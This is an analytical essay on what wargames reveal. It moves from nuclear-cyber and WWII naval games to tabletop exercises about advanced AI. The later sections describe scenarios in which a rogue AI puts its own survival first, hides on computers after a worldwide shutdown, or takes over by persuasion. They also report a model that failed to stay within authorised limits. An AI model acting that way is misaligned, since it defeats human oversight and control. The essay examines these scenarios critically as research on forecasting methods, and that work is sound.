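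No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, they were used by 21 per cent of teams that had only the exploit, 11 per cent of teams that had the exploit and were also vulnerable, and none of the teams without the exploit. The teams' plans suggest that confidence in a cyber weapon was more dangerous than vulnerability, because it encouraged teams to attack the other side's nuclear forces. Many strategists had expected the danger to come from vulnerable countries, which might fire early for fear of losing the ability to fire at all. Only nine teams used nuclear weapons, so the percentages are rough, but random assignment makes it unlikely that the teams with the exploit just happened to have more aggressive players.

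That finding may well have surprised the strategists. It is harder to attribute it to playing against someone, because the teams had no opponent to answer their moves, and the second scenario was the same whatever they had done in the first. Schneider and colleagues left out adjudication so that they could compare teams directly, but this makes the exercise closer to a long questionnaire completed by a committee than to the island game. Individuals given the same booklets might have shown the same pattern.

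Team discussions sometimes overrode individual views. One player, acting as head of state, reported being "overruled and impeached" for pushing to use nuclear weapons. A survey of that player alone would have recorded support for using nuclear weapons, which the team's plan did not include.

In the second scenario, just over 30 per cent of the teams that had not received the exploit wrote one into their plans anyway, and many relied on it heavily. The researchers had not told these teams that they had such a weapon or how well it would work. Schneider and colleagues conclude that the players drew on their own beliefs about cyber weapons, which tended to be overconfident. Critics say this happens in wargames, and it is unusually easy to see here because the researchers knew exactly what they had told each team. An analyst of an ordinary policy game might have reported that cyber attacks on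 nuclear systems would be central to a future crisis, without realising that the players had assumed it.

### Did different players play differently?

Schneider told The Record that her games had drawn former heads of state and foreign ministers, military cyber officers and people running technology companies. With that range of players, researchers can ask whether cyber experts play differently from nuclear experts. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* leaves a detailed answer to later work. The Hoover Institution, where Schneider works, lists gender and expertise among the subjects of published and forthcoming pieces from the series.

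The paper says that those who used the exploit included nuclear experts, cyber experts, students and members of the public. In the second scenario, 25 of the 27 all-male teams put their nuclear forces on alert, compared with 10 of the 14 teams that were mostly women. But these numbers are small, and the mix of men and women probably varied between venues along with rank and profession, so something other than gender could explain the gap.

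The differences between games are much larger. Someone used a nuclear weapon in 73 per cent of SIGNAL games with only high-yield weapons, but only 9 per cent of teams in the International Crisis Wargame used one, even when facing an invasion. The figures aren't fully comparable, because a SIGNAL game has two nuclear-armed players and several rounds in which either can fire. The players also differed. Still, the gap resembles the one at RAND. Nuclear use was common in a game of points and hexagons and rare in one where a cabinet had to write down and explain its plan. A sponsor who wants to know where a finding came from should probably look at the rules before the choice of players.

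A finding that stays the same when the players change gives some reason to trust it, but less than it may seem. Experts and students alike used the exploit, and teams without one assumed they could get it. Yet Schneider and colleagues say that a cyber weapon this effective is unlikely to exist unless a country has built a highly centralised nuclear command system with few backups. Repeating a game with new players can expose a belief that only some groups hold, but not one that they all share. This is a particular worry for games about AI whose players already agree about the risks.

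## Have wargames made discoveries that were later confirmed?

No war has tested what SIGNAL and the International Crisis Wargame suggested about nuclear weapons. Some older games are easier to check, because they dealt with campaigns already under way or begun within a few years. Defenders of wargaming often cite them as proof that games can lead to discoveries.

Showing that a wargame made a discovery that was later confirmed requires three things. The first is a record of what people believed before the game, because players who know how a war ended easily misremember what they expected. The second is evidence that the finding came from play rather than from the players' existing beliefs or the designers' inputs. The third is confirmation from outside the game, such as enemy documents or later battles. An official's decision to act on a finding doesn't confirm it, because officials can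 act on mistaken findings.

### Discoveries that the designers had supplied

Halstead, in *Plans, Pedagogy, and Paper Wars*, warns that case studies in the wargaming literature are "frequently illustrative, superficial and inaccurate". One of his examples is a British Army game from 1905. The UK Ministry of Defence's handbook says it let Britain "presciently anticipate the Schlieffen plan", Germany's plan to attack France through Belgium. Halstead checked the records and found that the German march through Belgium was a condition of the scenario. The organisers had told the players about it before the first turn, so the players could not have discovered it.

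The scenario also got the timing and size of the German invasion wrong. It had Germany entering Belgium several months into a war with only about seven corps, whereas in 1914 the Germans invaded in the first days with a much larger force. According to the historian John Gooch, whom Halstead cites, the game left a belief in the army that Britain would have plenty of time, and this took "some years to eradicate". That belief was false, and playing the game had not produced it.

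A Russian game held in Kiev in April 1914 has a similar reputation. It is usually credited with revealing the danger that the lakes of East Prussia would separate two invading Russian armies and let the Germans defeat them one at a time. That August the Germans destroyed one of those armies at Tannenberg. But Halstead points out that in the game the Germans attacked first, and the Russians began their invasion only at the end, after three German corps had left for France. The danger posed by the lakes was "obvious to anyone who could read a map". The Russian General Staff had organised the game mainly to persuade doubtful commanders that its war plan was sound.

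Designers' inputs have shaped the findings of recent games too. In June 2001, former senior officials played Dark Winter, a game about a smallpox attack on the United States. Sam Nunn, a former senator who played the president, told Congress that the game had convinced him the country was unprepared. In *Why Wargaming Works*, Perla and McGrady (2011) object that the designers had assumed each case would lead to ten more, which made a catastrophe almost impossible to stop. The country may well have been unprepared, but much of the players' desperation came from that assumption.

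### The Western Approaches Tactical Unit

The best-known claim that a wargame made a discovery comes from Liverpool in 1942. German submarines, or U-boats, were sinking the merchant ships that carried food and fuel to Britain. These ships crossed the Atlantic in convoys, sailing in columns surrounded by escort warships. In January the Royal Navy set up the Western Approaches Tactical Unit to study the problem and train escort officers. Gilbert Roberts, a retired naval officer, ran it with a staff of Wrens, members of the Women's Royal Naval Service, and they used the floor as a giant game board.

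Parkin (2020) gives the standard account in *The Wargame That Revealed a Nazi U-Boat Tactic*. Naval officers widely believed that U-boats fired at convoys from outside. Roberts replayed the previous month's battle over convoy HG.76, moving the models in two-minute steps along the courses in the official reports. He noticed that a U-boat had sunk the *Annavore*, which was sailing in the middle of the convoy, and wondered whether the U-boat had been inside the convoy too.

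Roberts telephoned submarine service headquarters, and its commander, Admiral Sir Max Horton, happened to answer. Roberts asked him whether he would ever have crept in among the ships of a convoy to fire during the previous war. Horton said of course he would, because it was "the only way of pressing home an attack".

Roberts and two of the Wrens, Jean Laidlaw and Janet Okell, then worked out how a U-boat could have got in unseen. The only route that fitted was from behind, where lookouts rarely checked, and on the surface, where the U-boat could outrun the convoy. After firing at close range, it would dive and wait for the convoy to pass overhead.

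That night, Roberts played a U-boat captain and the two women played the escorts. Escorts usually raced away from the convoy, dropping depth charges more or less at random. Laidlaw and Okell kept theirs around the convoy, each escort sweeping a triangle and listening for the submarine, and they found it at once. Laidlaw named the manoeuvre Raspberry. The next morning, Roberts demonstrated it to the sceptical admiral in command, Sir Percy Noble, who had it signalled to the fleet.

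### What the Navy believed before 1942

Some evidence of earlier practice doesn't depend on anyone's memory of the game. *Night Surfaced Attacks on Convoys*, a chapter of a US Navy report on the campaign, describes the orders British escorts received after heavy losses in the autumn of 1940. When a U-boat attacked, they were to steam outward for ten miles at full speed, firing star shell to light up the sea. These orders make sense only if the British expected to find the attacker outside the convoy. According to the chapter, U-boats normally fired from the convoy's side and fled on the surface.

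The Navy did have some evidence of what happened behind a convoy, though. In November 1940 a corvette stationed astern of one located a U-boat by sonar about an hour after two ships had been hit, and its depth charges brought up oil and wreckage. Later orders in the same chapter told escorts that the rear positions were the most important at night, and that they should also search behind the convoy. Roberts's finding would therefore have surprised some officers more than others.

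It did not surprise Horton, the head of Britain's own submarine service, at all. On Parkin's account, he already knew where a bold captain would fire from and confirmed it in one short telephone call. The Navy could have asked him at any time in the previous two years. It had also held Otto Kretschmer, Germany's most successful U-boat captain, since March 1941. The Naval Intelligence Division's *"U 99": Interrogation of Survivors* (1941) describes him as calm, friendly and able to speak English quite well. He might still not have explained his methods to his captors, and the report warns that prisoners' statements could not always be verified.

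This famous discovery seems to fall short of the asking baseline, because asking the right man the right question produced the answer. A defender of games can fairly reply that nobody asked that question until Roberts saw the *Annavore* in the middle of his floor. But at that stage he was only moving models along recorded tracks, with nobody making decisions on the other side. He was reconstructing a battle, and someone marking the sunken ships on a chart might have noticed the same thing. The part that was clearly a game came afterwards, when the three of them tried out a response.

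### One man's memoirs

Much of this story may not have happened as Parkin tells it. In *Western Approaches Tactical Unit*, a set of slides for a wargaming convention, Carlson (2025) argues that the published history of the unit comes largely from Roberts. Both books about it, by Mark Williams (1979) and Parkin, draw heavily on Roberts's unpublished memoirs. He wrote most of them in the 1960s, more than twenty years after the events, when he was ill and his memory was failing. Carlson's slides have not been peer reviewed, but he cites Admiralty files and calls the unit one of the best examples of an organisation using wargames to solve military problems.

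Carlson finds that Raspberry took longer to develop and was less original than the memoirs suggest. Commander Frederic Walker, an experienced submarine hunter, had already devised a manoeuvre called Buttercup, in which escorts searched together to force a U-boat under water. Walker commanded the escorts of HG.76, the convoy that Roberts replayed, and his ships sank four U-boats. Raspberry extended Buttercup from one side of the convoy to the whole perimeter and had the escorts turn inward and search by sonar first. Carlson thinks it took more than a month to develop, and he dates its first use to May 1942. The unit therefore seems to have adapted existing tactics more than it invented new ones, although play may still have helped it choose the changes.

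The sources also disagree about whether the discovery was true. According to Carlson, German documents and captains' biographies contradict Roberts's assumptions that U-boats fired from inside the convoy lanes and submerged afterwards. *The Strength of the Wolf is the Pack*, a peer-reviewed article by Lloyd, MacKay and Price (2025), says that the most successful U-boat captains did slip through the escorts and attack from inside, and that some then let the convoy pass over them.

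Both could be partly right, because captains differed. Lloyd and colleagues note that as the aces were lost, novices without the skill to attack this way took over more and more of the boats. Kretschmer and two other leading aces had been lost in March 1941, ten months before the unit opened. Roberts may have correctly worked out how the best captains fought at a time when such attacks were becoming less typical.

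### Did Raspberry sink U-boats?

In May 1943 the Allies sank 42 U-boats, and Germany temporarily withdrew the rest from the North Atlantic. This victory is weak evidence that Raspberry worked. Lloyd and colleagues attribute it to a long build-up of escorts, weapons, sensors, training, tactics and air cover. Carlson says the Navy cancelled Raspberry that same month and replaced it with a manoeuvre that returned to Buttercup's order of searching, first by eye and then by sonar.

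Neither Parkin nor Carlson compares escorts that used Raspberry with similar escorts that did not, and measuring what it achieved would require that comparison. Lloyd and colleagues call the unit's tactics highly effective, but their sources for this include Williams and Parkin, so the claim traces back partly to Roberts.

Roberts's claims about other inventions are questionable. He said that the unit devised a defence against a new German homing torpedo in less than a day, and that no escort that used it properly was hit again. Carlson credits the defence to civilian engineers and counts nearly two dozen escorts hit by such torpedoes by the end of the war. Carlson also doubts a well-known story in which Horton played a submarine against Okell and lost five times in a row. He thinks Roberts, who was adjudicating, skewed the results.

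Carlson praises the unit for its teaching. About 5,000 officers took its one-week course between 1942 and 1945, and most escort commanders had begun the war with no formal training in fighting submarines. Sir Peter Gretton, a convoy escort commander, said that the course "made a number of very stupid officers really THINK". This training may have saved more ships than any new manoeuvre, but it could have done so by teaching things that somebody already knew.

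The evidence for a discovery is therefore mixed. British orders support the claim that many officers looked for U-boats in the wrong place. The crucial insight came partly from a reconstruction and partly from Horton, and it was true of some captains. The game on the floor probably helped improve an existing manoeuvre, but nobody has measured by how much.

### Nimitz and the war that held no surprises

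Between the world wars, officers at the US Naval War College wargamed a war with Japan more than a hundred times. Chester Nimitz, who had studied there and later commanded the US Pacific Fleet, said in 1960 that so many people had played out the war in so many ways that nothing in the real one was a surprise except the kamikazes, the Japanese pilots who deliberately crashed into ships.

Nimitz gave the college this generous praise about fifteen years after the victory, and it is hard to take literally. In August 1942 Japanese cruisers sank four Allied heavy cruisers in a night battle off Savo Island, helped by torpedoes whose range the US Navy had badly underestimated. American submarines also spent much of the war's first two years firing torpedoes that failed to explode. Perhaps he meant only that the general course of the war felt familiar.

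Even that would not make the games good predictors. If officers play a hundred different wars, at least one is likely to resemble the war that comes, and they will remember that one. To credit the games with a forecast, we would need a record of which outcomes the players thought likely and how many of those never happened. The kamikazes are also informative, because Nimitz names them as something the players had not foreseen in all those games. Schelling had said that no one can list the things that would never occur to him, and this tactic seems not to have occurred to the opponents in Rhode Island.

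A better candidate for a discovery is the change in how the Navy planned to cross the Pacific. Under early plans, the fleet would sail quickly to the Philippines. Historians often credit the games with showing that it would arrive too weak to win and would have to capture island bases on the way, as it later did. But planners in Washington were studying the same problems of distance and fuel, so it is hard to tell how much the games added.

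Perla and McGrady make the more modest claim that the games helped train the commanders who won the Pacific war. A commander who has played through many possible wars could well respond faster to the real one, even if no single game predicted it.

### Warnings that changed nothing

A game can also produce a finding that its sponsors reject. The best-known example is the game the Japanese navy held in May 1942 to rehearse its attack on Midway, an American island base. Mitsuo Fuchida and Masatake Okumiya, two Japanese officers who wrote a book about the battle after the war, say that an umpire rolled dice and ruled that American bombers from the island had scored nine hits and sunk two Japanese aircraft carriers. Rear Admiral Matome Ugaki, who was presiding, cut the hits to three and the losses to one carrier, which was later allowed back into play. Japan lost four carriers in the actual battle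 a month later.

In the real battle, bombers based on the island did not hit a single carrier. Dive-bombers from American carriers did the damage. On the narrow question of what land-based bombers could do, Ugaki's ruling was therefore closer to the truth than the dice result, even though the story seems to show an admiral throwing away a correct answer. An adjudicator who overrules a result he dislikes may still be correcting a bad rule.

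His ruling may still have done harm. The carriers were in danger while their aircraft were attacking the island, and the loss of two carriers in the game would have been a good reason to discuss that. We can blame the officers for not asking how they might lose their carriers, even though the game didn't predict how they would. The story also depends on the memories of men who already knew that the battle had ended in disaster, and Okumiya had been the umpire who threw the dice.

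The Sigma games of 1964 produced a more accurate warning. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff held them in April and September to explore the effects of greater military pressure on North Vietnam. In both, bombing failed to make the North give up its war in the South, and the American side was drawn in further. The United States began sustained bombing in March 1965 anyway, and by 1968 it had more than half a million troops in Vietnam.

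Events broadly confirmed Sigma's warning, which is unusual for a wargame, but it is less clear that the warning was new. A State Department study had already concluded early in 1964 that bombing was unlikely to stop the North, and some intelligence analysts agreed. The people playing North Vietnam were Americans with their own views on how its leaders would behave. Sigma may have made existing doubts more vivid and put them in front of senior officials, who went ahead with the bombing anyway.

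We can't tell whether play produced the warning from the fact that officials ignored it. They may have disbelieved it, or believed it and thought that withdrawal would be worse. Warnings are also easier to confirm when people ignore them. If the United States had listened to Sigma and stayed out, nobody could now show that the game had been right. Confirmed warnings therefore come disproportionately from games that people ignored, which makes wargames look less influential than they may have been.

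### Two studies for the same money

Compton, who complained in 2019 that expensive games produce obvious insights, later described what he thinks a better study looks like. *A Tale of Two Wargames* (Compton, 2022) tells of a US defence secretary who asks two people how to defend a certain region, each with the same amount of time and money.

The first is a famous wargame provider who holds one large event. Experts play the American and enemy sides, other experts adjudicate, and everyone leaves impressed. The provider reports that the United States would need a much larger force. He briefs Congress, and budgets change as a result.

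The second, a "lowly minion", hires a small team of planners, combat veterans, analysts and a commercial game designer. In their initial research, they notice that the military's plans for the region use maps several decades old. They study the terrain and find that people have altered it considerably since then. The team then builds a game with rigid adjudication, plays it perhaps a dozen times, and finds that the existing defence plans can't work on the present terrain.

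The discovery that the ground had changed came from the terrain study, not from play. The dozen plays showed how the change affected the plans. That could be a real contribution, because knowing that a landscape has changed does not tell a planner whether an army can still fight there as intended. But a planner who traced the old routes across the new map might have reached the same conclusion, and Compton doesn't say whether anyone tried.

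The team arrived at its replacement plan through weeks of argument. Its members then played another game about fifteen times and concluded that the new plan would work, but only briefly unless someone dealt with the enemy's air defences. This finding is easier to credit to play than the plan itself, since the team seems to have learned from it which problem to study next. The team and the regional military command then found a way to deal with the air defences, and the command changed its operational plan.

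Compton treats that change as proof of success. The change shows that people who had to take the study seriously were persuaded by it, but not that the new plan would win a war. The first study's conclusion that the United States needs a much larger force also contradicts the second's conclusion that existing forces are enough, and no war has settled which is right.

Readers can't check the story either. Compton calls it "entirely fictitious" but also says it happened almost exactly as he describes. He is arguing for the minion's method, and in his account the famous provider finds nothing useful. He doesn't record what either group believed at the start, so we can't tell whether the provider's experts already thought the force was too small.

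Even if every detail is accurate, the effect of the games is as hard to separate from that of the research around them as in the studies Compton praised in 2019. To find out what the games added, someone would have to give the minion's team the same maps, specialists and months of work, but no games, and see whether it reached the same plan.

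## What have games about advanced AI found, and what did their players already think?

In Compton's story, nobody could separate the effect of the games from the weeks of research around them. Games about advanced AI are even harder to assess, because many of their players already work on AI or its risks. Most of these games are set in the future, so events have tested few of their findings. Organisers also seldom publish what players believed beforehand. Whether a finding came from the rules, the players' beliefs or the play is therefore largely a matter of judgement.

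### Two governments and two companies

The best documented of these games is Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise that grew out of role-play sessions at Oxford and Cambridge. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) reports lessons from 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours of play.

Four teams play the governments of the United States and China and two technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn covers two years. A team chooses any two policy actions its members can think of and decides how to spend its research capacity on a "technology tree", which shows which AI advances lead to others. Teams choose without knowing what the others have chosen, and they can keep some choices secret. The facilitator then decides what happens, using dice and scores for each team's budget and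 its military, cyber and "soft" power.

The top of the tree is what the designers call radically transformative AI, which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A team that deploys it rolls dice to find out whether it is safe.

Few of the players were new to the subject. In at least 10 of the 43 games, more than half the players worked on AI development or governance, and in another 15, more than half were training to do so. At most four games had no players with expert knowledge. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to be very aware of AI risk. Other groups came from universities, think tanks, AI companies and insurers, but most heard of the game by word of mouth, which kept the range of players fairly narrow.

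### Three people's memories of 43 games

The study's findings are the recollections of three facilitators, Shahar Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher, who had also helped design the game. Alexander Saeri, a co-author who had not run any of the games, led them through a structured elicitation. The facilitators agreed on three questions: what policymakers need to know, what kept happening in the games, and how their own views had changed. Each wrote answers alone, and then they grouped the answers and discussed them.

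The facilitators could refresh their memories with forms they had filled in after 17 of the games and, for about a quarter of the games, a report to the client. For many of the rest they relied on memory alone, and some of those games were about four years old.

The published lessons of 43 games are, in effect, three experts' answers to careful questioning. That is a reasonable way to collect what facilitators know, but nobody asked them the same questions in 2020, so we can't tell how many of their answers they would have given before running any games. Readers also can't tell exactly how often most things happened, because the paper generally uses phrases such as "most games" and "quite a few games".

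Gruetzemacher and colleagues warn that the three facilitators, as designers, pushed the stories in particular directions "both explicitly and implicitly". They also warn that the facilitators had regularly compared notes, so their reflections are not independent. Agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among three people who had not conferred.

### What the rules supplied

The table sorts some of the reported findings by where they probably came from. The last column is a judgement, since there is no record of the players' earlier beliefs.

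| What the facilitators reported | What the game supplied | Probable source |
|---|---|---|
| Players gather researchers, data and chips | Research capacity determines how fast a team advances | Rules |
| Companies outrun government policy | Companies race ahead unless governments act early | Rules |
| US elections upset long-term plans | The US team faces an election every two turns | Rules, and players' views of the parties |
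| The side losing a race often attacks the leader | Teams have victory conditions and military and cyber power | Rules and prior beliefs |
| The Chinese government and company act as one | They are separate teams, and nobody tells them to cooperate | Prior beliefs |
| Teams cheat on agreements to slow AI down | The facilitator may ask each team in secret whether it will cheat | Play, prompted by a rule |
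| No team delays deployment because of safety | The facilitator offers the choice in almost every game | Possibly play |

The facilitators accept that experts on international relations would expect many of these trends, but say that other trends would surprise them. The idea that races are dangerous was not new, since Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh published an article on the risks of an AI race in 2018, before Intelligence Rising had its first structured rules.

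Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) reported that the project "validates growing alarm" about competition leading to the reckless adoption of unsafe technology. The game puts its players in a race, so it can't confirm that one will happen. It can suggest how a race might go wrong, for example through a last-minute attack on whoever is ahead.

The game's two stated purposes are to raise awareness of catastrophic AI risk and to explore possible futures. The designers made AI progress faster in the game than they expected in reality, so that players would conclude that real progress might be faster than they had thought. They also wanted the world's politics to stay recognisable in the game. To their "chagrin", real progress up to 2024 was closer to the game's pace than to their own estimates.

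Some players therefore probably left with a belief that was new to them and roughly true. But the belief came from a setting that the designers chose for other reasons and didn't believe themselves. Playing may have made fast progress easier to take seriously, but a short briefing could have told the players the same thing.

### Changes of mind

More surprisingly, the three facilitators over the years became more accepting of China "winning" an AI race, especially if an agreement protected the independence of Western states. They live in Britain and the United States and describe themselves as strongly committed to Western values. The change went against their sympathies, so it is hard to dismiss as an opinion they brought with them.

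Their reason was that players on the Chinese government team tended to put safety first, so the games that China won were often those in which somebody had reduced the risks as far as possible. But most of the players came from Europe and North America. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say many of them were less comfortable playing China than Western governments or firms, and doubt that even confident players portrayed China accurately.

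The rules may have helped China too. In the 2024 preprint of the same paper, an American attempt to nationalise an AI company has to pass extra checks, which represent opposition in Congress or a lawsuit from the company. Complete nationalisation was easier in China, and the facilitators thought it made coordination on safety easier.

The facilitators may therefore have learned mostly how Western players imagine China, much as RAND's Red teams may have shown how American analysts imagined the Soviet Union. Things other than the games could also have changed the facilitators' minds, since all three worked on AI professionally during four years in which the subject changed enormously.

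The facilitators also believe that players changed their minds. They saw some players come to accept that AI could transform society, and others lose confidence in their own forecasts. Players tended to worry about privacy, disinformation and biased algorithms in the early turns, and about catastrophe later. The technology tree could have produced that shift by itself, because it makes the AI more powerful every turn. According to the preprint, these are facilitators' impressions, and a separate study will use surveys and interviews.

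### Nobody waited

No team delayed deploying radically transformative AI because of imminent safety concerns, and this is the finding that best fits the defenders' argument. Many of the players knew about AI safety, and those on the company teams often spoke about its importance. If the players had been asked in a questionnaire whether a company should release a powerful system that might be unsafe, many would probably have said no. If so, their moves differed from the opinions they would have stated, as in the Panalba case.

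But a good questionnaire would also ask what players think a company would do. Players were supposed to act as real executives would, so someone who already thinks AI companies are reckless may deploy a dangerous system in the game, and the finding would then be that player's opinion of AI companies.

The approaching end of the game may also have affected what teams did. Teams often reached radically transformative AI on the final turn, when there was no later turn in which they could benefit from waiting. SIGNAL's players had a similar reason to use nuclear weapons in their last round. Running some games for two more turns, without telling players when they would end, would help show how much the deadline mattered.

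### Exercises that begin with a forecast

The AI Futures Project is an American non-profit that forecasts how AI will develop. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems speed up AI research and become superhuman by the end of 2027. According to a blog's teaching walkthrough, preparing the scenario involved about 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from more than 100 people. More than 200 people have taken part in the exercise, according to a listing by SHRM, an American association for human resources professionals. The AI Futures Project offers on its *About Us* page to run the exercise for others.

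None of these numbers shows which parts of the scenario came from play. Later exercises also use the scenario's pace of progress, so if their players conclude that AI could get out of control within months, they are partly repeating its forecast.

Forecasters have also tried something closer to asking people what they think without a game. *Scenario forecasting workshop materials and learnings* describes a workshop where people spent two hours reading and discussing, then four hours alternating between silent writing and discussion in small groups. They wrote their own scenarios and forecast how AI systems would score on seven tests. Nobody seems to have compared the ideas from such a workshop with those from a game of the same length.

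One exchange suggests that readers can sometimes think of strategies that players miss. A reader of *AI 2027* proposed several strategies that people in the scenario might try. A member of the project agreed that the strategies were plausible but said that nobody had tried them in the project's wargames, perhaps because the players lacked imagination. He called the reader's objection the best the project had received.

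### Playing the rogue AI

In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, AI researcher Steven Adler describes playing the AI in one of these exercises. A dozen people sat around a table. Their roles included US president and chief of staff, and one man played everyone working on AI safety. Each half-hour round represented a few months, and the AI grew more capable at the rate forecast in *AI 2027*.

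Dice determined what the AI would value, and Adler, who played the AI, rolled one that would put its own survival above doing what was right for humanity. He already believed that nobody knows how to make AI systems behave as we want, so he thought a misaligned AI was possible before he rolled one. The game may still have changed how he thinks about what such an AI would do.

Adler points out that he isn't a superintelligence, and that a real one would probably make better plans. Every game of this kind has the same problem. A human can play a president reasonably well, but not something much cleverer than any human, so the players and the facilitator have to guess what it could accomplish.

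The ending of another exercise based on *AI 2027*, held in Washington, depended on such a guess. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, a blog post by one of the players, describes the group as well-known AI thinkers and current or former officials. When the AI openly went rogue, the players shut down AI systems around the world, but this took a few months. By then a superintelligent AI was hiding on a few computers, and the players largely agreed that it would probably outmanoeuvre everyone.

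The players stopped before the AI had won and judged that it would, which Rubel would call an opinion and not a game result. The blogger adds that in classic thinking about AI risk, a single rogue superintelligence means the end for humanity, so the players may well have agreed on this before the game.

The players' own decision to shut everything down also removed the other AI systems that might have competed with the rogue one. This drawback is a more useful finding, because a government could easily make the same choice. An interview might have revealed it too, if a planner had been asked what else a worldwide shutdown would switch off.

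Players disagree about how much the exercise itself adds. One thought a similar game lasting an hour and a half had taught them about as much as the AI Futures exercise, which took more than six hours. The same player wished the outcomes depended less on what the person running the game had time to decide on the spot.

### When China wants the pause

Another player took part in two AI Futures exercises, with the roles of the United States and China reversed between them. One resembled a scenario called Plan A, in which the American leadership is more competent and more worried about AI than the organisers expect it to be in reality. The United States led an international agreement to pause AI development, and the humans won easily. In the other, called Optimal China, China was competent and worried and considered both human extinction and American dominance unacceptable, and the AIs won easily.

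The player attributes this to the two countries' bargaining positions. If the United States proposes a pause and China refuses, the Americans can go back to winning the race and accept some risk of an AI takeover. China would then lose, so it has good reason to accept almost any deal that gives it a share of the future. In the Plan A game, China couldn't win support for a counterproposal even from economic partners such as Brazil, which were afraid to oppose the United States. If China proposes the pause, it has little to offer an American government that is leading the race and doesn't fear a takeover, so it could have no leverage even if it were ahead on safety.

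Much of this follows from the starting position, in which the United States had more computing power and international influence and superintelligence was only about nine months away. An interviewer who asked "what could China offer?" might have got the same answer. Still, the idea that a pause depends on who proposes it is more specific than the belief that races are dangerous, and playing both versions was a good way to notice it.

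Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, thought China had not been bold enough. He would have liked it to push harder for a deal early on, and wanted to try the scenario again. If he is right, the result reflects how one team played more than China's position. Nobody can tell whether he is right, because there was only one game of each kind and the AI's goals were drawn at random.

A smaller discovery from the Optimal China game is easier to attribute to the game itself. When conventional missiles destroyed data centres that held much of the world's computing power, Taiwan immediately became more important because it makes most advanced chips. Suppose the world has 100 units of computing power and Taiwan adds 3 each month. If missiles destroy 70 units, Taiwan's monthly addition rises from 3 per cent of the total to 10 per cent of what remains. The calculation is easy, but someone had to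 think of destroying the data centres before there was a reason to do it.

The same player was less sure of another lesson, that an AI could take over the world by persuasion before it was superhuman at persuading people. Real AI systems might be less persuasive than the ones in the game, whose powers depended on what the participants assumed.

### Animal advocates in a world war

In September 2025, 19 leaders of the animal welfare movement met in Warsaw to play a version of the AI Futures exercise. Sentient Futures, which ran the exercise, wanted to test whether the movement's strategies would survive rapid AI progress. It used the players' expertise to assign roles, which included governments, AI companies, meat producers, campaigners, funders and the media. The group played four rounds in three hours.

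The game's scenario began in January 2029, when China introduced an AI-run system for farming caged chickens at home and in parts of Africa. The American government banned cultivated meat in the first round. Campaigns against the chicken farms had little effect, because the meat was cheap and plentiful. As the risk of war grew, governments cared more about food supplies than about animals. A short pause in AI development collapsed, and by the final round a third world war seemed likely.

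Sentient Futures reports that every run of the exercise ended in escalation between the United States and China. But all the versions were based on the AI Futures exercise, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The same is true of Averch and Lavin's three European crises, which were all set where American forces were weak. The organisers said that the game was not meant as a prediction, and that if they ran it again they would make players use more of their moves on animals and fewer on the AI race.

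The findings about campaigning are less obviously restatements of the game's premises. In the game, vegan employees at an AI company went on strike over the use of its technology in farming, and the strike worked for a while. Then the game's organisers announced that American companies had developed artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which could replace the strikers, and the government ordered the company to fire them. The announcement made the strike likely to fail, but the players had chosen to rely on it and then saw it stop working. Campaigners who plan around sympathetic employees might not have asked how long the company will need those employees.

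One participant reported a stronger belief that time to influence the future for animals is running out. The game may have changed beliefs more than games for AI specialists do, since these players' expertise was mostly outside AI. However, the organisers also recommended that players read about strategies for transformative AI beforehand. Without a questionnaire between the reading and the first move, we can't tell how much of the change came from the reading and how much from the game.

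### Games for officials

RAND has run hundreds of games about the arrival of AGI. It presents these *"Day After" AGI Games* as a way to prepare policymakers, business leaders and others for crises, which a game can do well without producing any findings.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of Robot Insurgency, one of RAND's scenarios. Players acted as the senior members of the US National Security Council during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They had to work out what the attack meant for the country and recommend a response. Because the designers supplied the attack, the games could provide evidence about how people respond to rogue agents, but not about whether such agents will appear.

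*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe developed them with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute. In each, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet ministers in a scenario where criminals used FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed AI model, to launch cyberattacks.

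These players are useful for the dispute about wargames because they come from governments and not mainly from the AI risk community. But the organisers based the exercises on the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, so AI specialists still defined the threat. The officials could add knowledge of their own governments, such as which ministry would have the authority to act, though the organisers might have learned that from interviews too.

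Players can also get their conclusions from the briefing. In *Responding to the Unknown* (2025), the Institute for Security and Technology describes a crisis simulation in Washington in April 2025 at which it used its own research to brief the players before they faced a crisis. If the players ended up agreeing with that research, they might have done so before making any decisions.

### What happened in 2026

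Some of these findings can now be compared with real events. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks in the summer of 2026. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the planned release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

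OpenAI's decision to hold back a model gives some reason to doubt that companies always press ahead, but it doesn't test the decision that players faced in Intelligence Rising, where no team delayed deployment over safety. Those teams were deciding whether to deploy radically transformative AI at the end of a race, while OpenAI was holding back one model in a series and could release another later.

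Some teams in Intelligence Rising did pause earlier, before anyone had developed AGI. According to the preprint, this often led to better outcomes but was "perhaps less realistic". The events of 2026 suggest that short pauses, at least, are more realistic than the facilitators thought. People could also have expected such pauses without playing, since Anthropic's safety policy had included a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company dropped the pledge in February 2026.

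The games' results on relations between the United States and China are harder to check against events. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold talks about advanced AI, and the United States announced a channel for dealing with AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In Intelligence Rising, talks between the two sides usually came late and failed, and the best outcomes followed years of building trust. The new talks could lead to either result.

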